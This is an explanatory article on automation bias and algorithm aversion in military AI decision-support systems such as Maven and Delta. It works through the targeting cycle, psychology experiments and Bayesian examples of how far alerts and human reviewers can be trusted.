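# Misplaced trust in AI advice in military decisions

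## What do soldiers use AI for, and what can go wrong between person and machine?

Misplaced trust in AI advice is a mismatch between how much people rely on a machine's output and how accurate that output is. In armed forces, it arises wherever software analyses information and a person formally makes the decision. The software may pick out a vehicle in drone video, sort a list of targets or draft an intelligence summary. An officer or analyst may then accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. Either mistake can lead to deaths, and a military that guards only against accepting wrong results will tend to reject more correct ones.

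An AI decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers a judgement or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Militaries had computerised aids long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, a 2024 review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang from the University of Southern Denmark, gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules, and the same input always gives the same answer. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large datasets, and people often cannot trace how such a system got from input to output. An officer who doubts the range calculation can redo it on paper, but nobody can redo an image-recognition model's classification of a blurred truck that way.

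### Systems in use

The main American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began labelling drone imagery in 2017. The software company Palantir has since built it into a platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it stable long-term funding, and called for AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone of our strategy" (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, Reuters report carried by Newsmax, 2026). A Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users by September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, *US Marine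 Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

Ukraine's Delta system puts drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images on a shared map of the battlefield. It has about 250,000 users, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«دلتا»... «العين الرقمية» لأوكرانيا في حربها التكنولوجية مع روسيا*, an Arabic summary of an investigation by Le Monde. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* that Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt it, though without access to Ukraine's combat data.

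*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Israel's military has used two systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Less is certain about these systems than about Maven or Delta. Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose review covers developments up to September 2024, warn that it is difficult to establish what part such software played in a particular strike without privileged access.

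GenAI.mil is a Pentagon portal to commercial chatbots, which run on large language models and can produce fluent but false text. The portal opened in December 2025 and now offers versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Grok for unclassified work; officials do not intend its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). In September 2026, a senior official said that more than 2 million people had used it in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The department employs a little over 3 million people.

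### The targeting cycle

Armed forces find, check, approve, strike and assess targets in a sequence called the targeting cycle. Nadibaidze and colleagues divide the part before the strike into designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving, and note that militaries could use decision-support software at every step.

An analyst might be watching drone video of a road when the software draws a box around a truck and labels it "enemy". This is detection, the first point at which AI advice enters the cycle. Real screens look much like this. Maven's display marks possible targets with yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones with blue outlines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Ukrainian command posts watch drone video with green boxes for Russian equipment, blue for Ukrainian forces and orange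 where friend and foe are hard to tell apart, according to *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. The orange boxes are useful because they warn the analyst that the identification is uncertain, which the label "enemy" alone does not.

The label "enemy truck" also combines two claims. The analyst can check whether the object is a truck by looking at its shape, but calling it "enemy" depends on who owns it and what the driver is doing, which the picture may not show.

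So the analyst, or the software, looks for more evidence. Radar may have followed the truck from a depot, and a listening post may have picked up a radio call nearby. Combining such material is called data fusion, and armies badly want it. Information in a modern war passes through dozens of systems that often cannot share it quickly, which leaves commanders waiting for hours or even days, as The Insider's *General AI* (2026) explains in an account of Palantir's work in Ukraine. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Fusion does save time, but once everything sits on one map, an analyst may find it harder to see that two seemingly separate confirmations come from the same doubtful sensor.

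The next steps are vetting and choice. Staff officers ask whether the truck is a lawful target, whether civilians are close by and whether it matters more than the forty other vehicles on the list. Software can rank the candidates and propose courses of action, or alternative ways to respond. One Maven tool suggests which aircraft or gun, and which munition, to assign to each target. Other programs estimate the effects of a given weapon or the likelihood of different scenarios.

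Advice of this sort is less reliable than detection, for a reason that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide for commanders. Some predictions, such as where a shell will land, rest on physical laws. Others concern what people will do, and nobody has accurate models or directly observed data for those. CSET says that no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. Yet a recommendation that depends on predicting the enemy's actions may appear on the same screen, in the same typeface, as one that depends on ballistics.

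A commander then approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a crew carries it out and the result is assessed. Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting, describes one such sequence. An officer typed in a Russian soldier's coordinates, a diamond appeared on the map of every unit nearby, and three attack drones took off within minutes. The first drone missed, its video and the location of the strike went to the other drone teams, and the cycle began again.

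The military also uses AI to prepare reports and orders. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, Terrill writes, and US officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. An Army team built a tool for security officials at the 2026 football World Cup that cut the time for a spot report, a brief account of an event just observed, from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times, where a much larger staff would traditionally need six to nine months.

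None of these figures measures accuracy. CSET warns that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some defence officials have raised the same worry about GenAI.mil. A false sentence in a summary is harder to check than a false box on a video, because the analyst can see the truck under the box, while the reader of a summary has to find the original document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

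### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which the International Committee of the Red Cross defines as weapons that, once someone has activated them, select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus, particularly at the United Nations talks, has overshadowed other uses of AI that may prove more influential.

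In the truck example, decision support leads to a strike only if a person acts on the label, while an autonomous weapon could go straight from the same detection to an attack. The detection software might be identical in both, so the category depends on what happens after detection. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve an action before it happens. Palantir describes Maven this way, saying that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

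That statement concerns formal authority, not how much thought goes into an approval. An analyst who confirms every box within two seconds is as much "in the loop" as one who spends ten minutes on each. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", which assumes that the software strengthens the human role. They point to many instances in which AI appears to diminish it.

### Trust, reliance and error

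Trust is what a person believes about the machine's advice, and reliance is what the person does with it. People usually rely more on advice they trust more, but not always. An analyst who thinks the labelling software is mediocre may still confirm its label for a truck because the truck is about to reach a tunnel and there is no other information. Another who thinks the software is excellent may hold off on confirming a label because the rules require a second source. A survey of how much soldiers trust AI therefore cannot establish what they will do with a particular label.

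Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn and colleagues, who review the research on it, distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a farmer's truck as enemy, and the analyst confirms the label even though the video shows crates of vegetables in the back. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, the software draws no box around a rocket launcher under trees beside the road, and the analyst, who is used to looking where the boxes are, takes the missing box as a sign that nothing is there and moves on.

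Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative, which is often the person's own judgement. The term does not apply to an analyst who ignores software that performs worse than she does, because she is right to ignore it.

The possible outcomes fit into a table.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
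|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct result: the truck is the enemy's and the analyst confirms the label | Commission error (the analyst confirms "enemy" on a farmer's truck) or omission error (the analyst passes over a launcher that has no box) |
| **The person rejects it** | Lost benefit: an enemy truck drives on; algorithm aversion, if the software was the more reliable judge | Successful correction: the analyst removes the label from the farmer's truck |

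The table classifies outcomes but doesn't show how the person reached them. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as enemy and is right about 90 of them. An analyst who confirms every label gets 90 correct results and 10 commission errors. An analyst who rejects every label catches all 10 mistakes but also rejects the 90 correct labels. The first analyst scores much better, but neither has added any information, because each gave the same response to every label. A human check adds something only if the person rejects wrong labels at a higher rate than correct ones.

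For the same reason, a single commission error does not prove automation bias. If the software is nearly always right and the video shows nothing suspicious, confirming a label that later turns out to be false may still have been a sensible decision. The evidence for bias is a pattern of people agreeing with the software when they had reason not to.

Kahn and colleagues treat strong automation bias as ruling out algorithm aversion, though low bias does not necessarily mean aversion. That seems correct for one person using one system for one task, but the same person can show both across different tasks. For example, an analyst may accept vehicle labels all day without checking them, yet delete every paragraph that a chatbot drafts.

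A military should want calibrated trust, which matches how accurate the system is in the situation at hand. This is difficult mostly because accuracy changes with the situation. Suppose the software gets 95 of 100 vehicles right in clear daylight and 60 of 100 in blowing dust. An analyst who knows only its average accuracy will trust it too little in clear daylight and too much in dust. CSET makes the general point that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so a good score on a test range in one country may be a poor guide to accuracy on a front line in another. The base rate, or how common the thing sought is among everything examined, also matters. An analyst should have less confidence in the label "enemy" on a road full of farm traffic than in the middle of an armoured column.

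### Why war differs from medicine and aviation

Psychologists have studied for decades the errors that doctors and pilots make when they work with automated advice. Kahn and colleagues note that behavioural research on automation bias in military settings is limited. Some of the civilian findings should apply to soldiers, since the underlying human psychology is the same, but military conditions differ, mostly for the worse.

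The largest difference from medicine is that an opponent wants the advice to be wrong. An army that works out what the other side's software looks for can cover its trucks, paint them, or park decoys in a field, and CSET lists deception among the things that skew military data. An accuracy figure can therefore go out of date because the enemy has read or guessed it. Even if the software stays the same, an analyst's trust in it may be well calibrated in March and misplaced by May.

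Soldiers also get poor feedback on their decisions. A biopsy can show whether a radiologist's suspicion was right, and investigators recover the flight recorders after an air accident. When a Ukrainian officer clicks on a Russian howitzer in Delta, a window shows when someone first detected it, how often units have attacked it and which units those were, according to Digi24. This record is valuable, but it mainly helps officers tell whether the target is still there. It would not show whether a burnt-out truck had belonged to a farmer. When an analyst rejects a correct label, there is even less evidence of the mistake, because the truck drives off and nobody learns what it was carrying. People who never find out which of their decisions were wrong have little basis for judging how far to trust the AI. The software's developers face the same shortage of feedback, since combat data is scarce.

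Time pressure can also make AI advice harder to check. Digi24 reports that anything moving in the wide belt along the Ukrainian front can come under attack within seconds of detection, and CSET warns that users' biases need the most watching in stressful situations. The analyst can ask for a second drone pass, but the truck may be gone by then, whereas a radiologist with a doubtful scan can often ask a colleague or order another scan.

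Surgeons and pilots also make irreversible mistakes, but many wrong diagnoses come to light before the treatment does harm, and a crew that notices a faulty autopilot early can usually take back control. Once a missile has hit the wrong truck, it is too late to correct the mistake. The strike may kill civilians, or it may mistakenly kill the attacker's own or allied forces, which is called fratricide. Holding fire can also cost lives. If the label was right and the analyst rejected it, the truck may deliver its rockets, and they may kill people.

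## Why do people accept wrong machine advice and reject right advice?

People usually perform better with a good decision aid than without one. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on health care, that most research shows this benefit but often overlooks the new errors that such systems can introduce. An analyst who accepts a wrong label from the software is therefore usually repeating a habit that has served her well. After one conspicuous mistake by the software, she may stop accepting its advice even when it is correct.

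### Advice replaces the search for evidence

In 1992 the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put pilots through a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning, though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (2026) that 75% of these pilots followed the faulty advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

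Mosier's group later defined automation bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. An analyst working without labelling software has to look at a truck's shape, load and route to judge whether it is hostile. The software gives her an answer before she has looked at any of these. Looking then seems like a way to confirm what she already knows, so she does less of it and never notices the crates of vegetables. When the software draws no box around an object, that can cut her search short in the same way.

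*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on course with a joystick while they watched gauges and reported their position on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

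| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |

The aid improved the overall score, but the gain came entirely from the 88 events it handled correctly. On the other 12, by subtraction, students with the aid responded correctly to fewer than six, while students without it got almost all of them right. General carelessness can't explain the gap, since both groups faced the same events. The aid was worth having in the simulator because every event counted equally, but for an analyst, one of those 12 could be the farmer's truck, where a mistake matters more.

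In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they must verify every instruction, and added the word "Verify" to the instructions that half the students received. Neither step significantly reduced errors. Students who learned about commission and omission errors beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 of six against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

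### Attention moves to other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency, where people detect fewer faults in an automated system than they would if they did the task by hand. This happens when people have several things to do at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

Suppose an analyst monitors three video feeds and a radio, and software labels the vehicles on the first feed. All morning she checks its labels and finds nothing to correct, while the other feeds and the radio keep giving her work to do. She starts checking the first feed every minute, then every five. This is sensible, since her attention is limited and the other work needs it more. But the better the software has performed, the less likely she is to be looking when it makes a mistake.

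*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed research in which consistently accurate automation led to more automation-bias errors than automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because a recent failure gives people a reason to keep watching a system, which they lack when they have seen only steady performance.

A more accurate system can bring less benefit than its developers expect if people check its output less. If the software mislabels 10 vehicles in 100 and the analyst catches half of those mistakes, five get through. If a new version mislabels only five but she stops checking, five still get through.

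Divided attention is only part of the explanation. Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people who had only one task and no distractions. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify.

### Checking costs time and may need hidden data

Skitka's students could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, but a doctor who doubts a drug warning has to open a reference work, find the entry and compare it with the patient's record. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, measured how often people do this. When prescribing software gave incorrect advice, fewer participants opened the relevant references than when they had no software. Those who spent a smaller share of their time viewing the references made more errors of both kinds. This is a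 correlation, and less careful people may both read less and make more errors, but the drop in checking when software was present fits Mosier's description well.

An earlier experiment by Lyell's group, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 final-year medical students simulated prescribing software. Correct alerts greatly reduced their errors. Jovchevski and colleagues report that incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler cases. Lyell and Coiera's review had associated automation bias with cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands, so the researchers expected complex cases and interruptions to increase the bias, but neither had any effect. The students skipped checks even without a heavy workload, although one may make skipping more likely.

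In other cases the person cannot check the advice at all. If the label "enemy" depends on a radio intercept and the screen shows only the video, the analyst may examine the truck for ten minutes without finding the error. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term "automation bias" for cases in which someone with the right expertise could have recognised the contrary evidence with reasonable effort. By that standard, an analyst who accepts the label has shown no bias, and efforts to prevent similar errors should examine what the screen leaves out.

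### A first answer anchors later judgement

Even when people check a machine's advice, the advice may bias their check. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. An analyst who has read the machine's label "enemy" may see long shapes under a tarpaulin as launch tubes, when she would otherwise have seen them as irrigation pipes.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe two medical experiments in which experts followed wrong advice from a computer. In one, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong recommendations made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. In the other, by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, on their own and with AI assistance. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, they adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment.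 The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct evaluation with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

The pathologists had already formed their own views and still gave some of them up. So asking an analyst to classify the truck before she sees the label might reduce the label's anchoring effect, but she would still have to decide what to do when the two answers differ.

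### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on automated industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to remove the unreliable human operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator must then monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation removes their chances to get it. Bainbridge noted that an experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than the routine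 job ever did.

An analyst who classifies 200 vehicles a shift by hand spends most of her time on easy ones and learns from them what ordinary farm traffic looks like. If software takes the easy vehicles and passes her only the doubtful ones, she has to judge the hardest cases without that background. Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

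Later experiments support her. In a 2014 meta-analysis of some of these experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. A NASA presentation describes the same trade-off and associates poor handling of failures with a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. When the system fails, an operator who has only watched for alarms has to work out the state of the process before responding, which someone who had been following it would roughly know.

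Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias tends to increase when a system recommends a specific action instead of only supporting analysis. This suggests that a display that pairs a target with a particular gun and munition causes more bias than one that shows where the target has been.

### Why people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion often begins with high expectations. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues) asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do the same task. Most expected the aid to do much better. People who expect this treat the aid's correct answers as normal and notice its mistakes.

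Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make errors tended to avoid or override it, even when it demonstrably outperformed human judgement. Participants also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who had made the same mistake. People may forgive the human because they assume that a person learns from an error or had an off day, but expect a machine to repeat it.

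Rejecting software's advice after seeing it make one mistake can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose the software labels 90 of 100 vehicles correctly and an analyst working alone labels 80 correctly. After she sees it label an ambulance as a rocket launcher, she relies on her own judgement instead, and makes 20 mistakes in every 100 vehicles rather than 10. She remembers the ambulance, but her ten extra mistakes look like ordinary difficult cases, and she may never learn of most of them.

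She would be right to stop using the software if its error with the ambulance revealed a real fault, such as an inability to recognise vehicles with red markings. A single error is weak evidence about average accuracy, but it can be strong evidence that the software handles a particular kind of case badly. She seldom knows, though, whether the error she saw was isolated or a sign of such a fault.

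Explaining why a machine makes mistakes can restore trust in it, sometimes too much. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people trusted an aid more once they had heard why it might make mistakes, even though they had been told that it had made twice as many errors as they had. So the same person can move from over-reliance to aversion when she sees an error, and back to over-reliance when someone gives her a plausible reason for the error.

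### What fluent text adds

Most of these experiments used short outputs, such as an alert, an instruction or a percentage. A large language model writes paragraphs and can give reasons for its conclusion. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on chatbots in the treatment of infectious diseases, warned that readers easily overlook invented statements in such text because they tend to defer to automated aids. Some experimental evidence now supports this. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong.

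That trial is evidence that doctors follow wrong text, but not that they follow it because it is well written. To test the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give people the same wrong diagnosis in both polished and clumsy wording.

There is still good reason to expect fluency to affect trust. When a junior officer writes a report on something he has not understood, he is often vague, contradicts himself or leaves out the awkward part. Readers learn to look for these signs. A language model can write as smoothly about a depot that does not exist as about one that does, so its errors can lack the signs that readers still rely on.

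An analyst may also treat the reasons given in a summary as a substitute for checking its conclusion. When the system gives only a label, she at least knows that she has seen no evidence. But a summary may state that the truck is hostile because it left a known depot at night and stopped near a radio transmitter. These reasons read like evidence, so she may feel that she has verified the conclusion when she has only read more of the same system's output. Dzindolet's finding about explanations suggests that such reasons could raise trust without any gain in accuracy, though her participants were not using language models.

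People may also respond to the fact that advice comes from an AI, however it is worded. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) had participants judge from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate in a trust game with money-like stakes, then showed some of them advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Among participants who had judged the stranger very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% cooperated after AI advice to do so. The expert's advice had no significant effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite this as evidence that people will follow an AI against both the stranger's record and their own assessment.

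### A mental shortcut or excess trust?

Researchers explain automation bias in two ways. One is that people save effort by using the machine's answer instead of doing their own search. The other is that people overestimate the machine's abilities and so trust its answer too much.

The accounts predict different behaviour when an analyst receives a wrong label. If she is taking a shortcut, she will not have looked at the crates, and her error should disappear once someone points them out. She should also make more of these errors when checking takes more work. If she trusts the software too much, she may see the crates and still confirm the label, perhaps reasoning that the software has picked up something she can't see. Her errors should then depend on the software's reputation and on whether she has seen it fail.

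Skitka tested this with imaginary emergencies. In one, 70 students read that a flight computer reported a fire in the first engine while the gauges showed the second one failing. She told them how reliable each source was, which varied from case to case, and asked which engine they would shut down. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it. The general preference for the computer disappeared once the contrary evidence was in plain view, as the shortcut account predicts. But these students were not flying a plane, and they had exact reliability figures, which an analyst looking at a truck through blowing dust does not have.

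In two further scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, the students showed a different bias. They tended to favour whichever source, computer or gauges, indicated that they should act. The tendency was strongest when doing nothing seemed dangerous, and it disappeared in the car scenario when stopping meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a preference for action. That preference would also favour trusting a warning that a truck is about to fire rockets.

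Skitka's simulator results are harder to explain with one account. The students underrated the aid on average, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet they followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions, which is difficult to explain by excess trust. But students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 and −0.44 for the two kinds of error. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the task made more, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

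The best evidence of excess trust comes from people who follow the machine despite having seen evidence against its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias, and use weak automation bias for the failure to look for such evidence. They say Rosbach's pathologists showed strong bias when they abandoned 38 correct evaluations. In their view, trust is excessive if it goes beyond what the system can actually do, however unsure the person feels. This answers a possible objection that the pathologists were unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system has little data on people with irregular incomes, yet accepts its verdict on such an applicant.

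The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who knew about the weakness, but less so for the pathologists. Changing their minds made things worse 38 times and better 29 times, a difference small enough to arise by chance. A person can also defer sensibly and still be wrong. Klingbeil's experiment is stronger evidence, because the expert's advice had no comparable effect.

Both accounts are probably right about different situations. Skitka and her colleagues argued in 2000 that belief in a computer's superiority strongly predicts compliance when all the information is easy to see, while attention and effort matter more when the information takes work to find. An analyst with the crates in the middle of her screen is closer to the first situation, while an analyst who must request another drone pass is closer to the second. A lecture on the software's limits may do little to help the second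 analyst.

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests a cause that may not fit, and therefore a remedy that may not fit either, usually training or a new procedure. They were thinking particularly of omission errors with alerting systems. For example, an analyst can distrust the labelling software and still miss a launcher under the trees because the software's bright boxes drew her eye elsewhere.

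Some people also follow a machine's advice to protect themselves, even when they doubt it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that estimates the risk of reoffending. Many respondents did not consider it particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk attached to their decisions. An officer who must always justify rejecting a recommendation, but never accepting one, has the same incentive, even if he has read all the evidence and thinks the software is mediocre.

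## How much trust in a machine's advice would be right?

To judge how much to trust an alert, an analyst needs three numbers: how often the software flags a real enemy vehicle, how often it flags another vehicle by mistake, and how common enemy vehicles are on the road she is watching. To decide whether to act, she also needs to weigh the harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

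In an invented example, a recogniser flags 90% of enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of all others, and 2% of the vehicles on a road belong to the enemy. Of 10,000 vehicles, 200 are the enemy's, and the recogniser flags 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. So the analyst gets 670 alerts, of which 180, or about 27%, are right.

Bayes' rule does this calculation for any set of numbers. If b is the base rate, h the share of enemy vehicles that the software flags, and f the share of other vehicles that it flags, then:

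probability that an alert is right = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

In the example, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27. The result is low because other vehicles outnumber the enemy's by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If half the vehicles were the enemy's, the recogniser would be right in 95% of its alerts. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that Patriot air-defence crews in Iraq in 2003 faced about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile attack. At that ratio, the recogniser would be right in fewer than one alert in 200.

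An officer who hears that a system is "95% accurate" can't tell from that figure how far to believe an alert. The recogniser classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so its developer could truthfully call it 95% accurate. But software that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on the same road.

False alerts also use up attention. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says in Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the first algorithms Project Maven sent to Somalia flickered on and off and were "picking up everything". The analysts soon stopped using them, which was probably sensible at the time. After some adjustment, though, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen.

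### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer looks at each of the 670 alerts. When he actually checks one, he has an 80% chance of rejecting it if it is false and a 10% chance of rejecting it if it is true. If he checks them all, he approves 162 true alerts and 98 false ones, so about 62% of his approvals are right. If he defers to the machine in three cases out of four, only about 31% of his approvals are right.

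| | True alerts kept | False alerts kept | Share right | Enemy vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 180 | 490 | 27% | 20 |
| Reviewer checks every alert | 162 | 98 | 62% | 38 |
| Reviewer checks one in four | about 176 | 392 | 31% | about 24 |

A reviewer's value depends on how much more often he passes true alerts than false ones. When he checks every alert, he passes 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, a ratio of 4.5. When he defers to the machine most of the time, he passes 97.5% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, a ratio of about 1.2. At a ratio of 1, the alerts he passed would be no more reliable than the ones he received, however many he rejected.

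Real people can come close to the deferring reviewer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered difficult questions after seeing a model's two candidate answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, a ratio of about 1.3. The experiment did not involve targeting decisions, but GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) includes Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

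### When to act on an alert

The careful reviewer removes 392 false alerts but also rejects 18 true ones. This is worthwhile only if the 392 false alerts would have done more harm than missing the 18 true ones.

Let p be the probability that a target is the enemy's, W the cost of a wrong strike and M the cost of a missed enemy. A strike is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Holding fire is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M. Striking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

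act only if p > W / (W + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. In missile defence it can be much lower. If a missile that gets through would do nine times as much harm as an interceptor fired at something harmless (again an invented figure), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a warning system had the recogniser's figures, its crew should fire on an alert even though it would probably be wrong, with only a 27% chance of being right.

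A planned strike on a parked truck calls for a higher threshold, because the drone can stay overhead, there may be another chance tomorrow, and a wrong strike could kill a farmer's family. If the wrong strike is 19 times as bad as letting the truck go, the threshold is 95%. The careful reviewer's 62% falls well short. To reach 95% while still rejecting 10% of true alerts, he would have to catch about 98% of the false ones.

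The threshold also determines when the reviewer should be able to stop an action. An alert he has checked and rejected still has a 4.4% chance of being true, since 18 of his 410 rejections are real enemies. The missile crew's threshold is 10%, so they should hold fire when he objects. If a miss were 30 times as bad as a wrong shot, the threshold would be about 3%, and they should fire despite his objection.

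Brookings reports that Patriot crews are now allowed to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire, but typically engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode.

Acting on a machine's alert can be easier to justify at sea. Manson says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026) that people expect the US military to accept more risk of error in a Pacific naval war than on land, and much more than in a city. The argument is that commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so nearly everything left in it would be hostile. An alert would then be more likely to be right, and acting on a wrong one would be likely to kill fewer civilians. But this depends on the commercial ships having left, which the software can't establish by detecting a ship.

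### When conditions change

The recogniser's 5% false-alarm rate could be an average of very different conditions. Suppose testers ran half their trials in clear air, where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless vehicles, and half in dust, where it wrongly flagged 9%. With the same 90% hit rate and 2% base rate, an alert is right 65% of the time in clear air and 17% in dust. Using the 5% average gives 27%, which is too low for clear air and too high for dust. An officer who requires an alert to be at least 50% likely to be right should act on alerts in clear air, but he won't if he knows only the average.

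Maven's accuracy has fallen sharply in new surroundings. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was green. In Ukraine they failed to recognise tanks or find objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores recovered after the Americans collected new images and had the algorithms retrained. But that took time, and she notes that speed matters most in the opening days of a war.

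According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Analysts also see less in those conditions, so the gap there could be wider or narrower. Maven's defenders told Manson that software can search far more territory than people can and pass what it finds to a human for checking. It may therefore be useful for finding images that analysts would never have opened, even if it is worse than they are at judging a single image.

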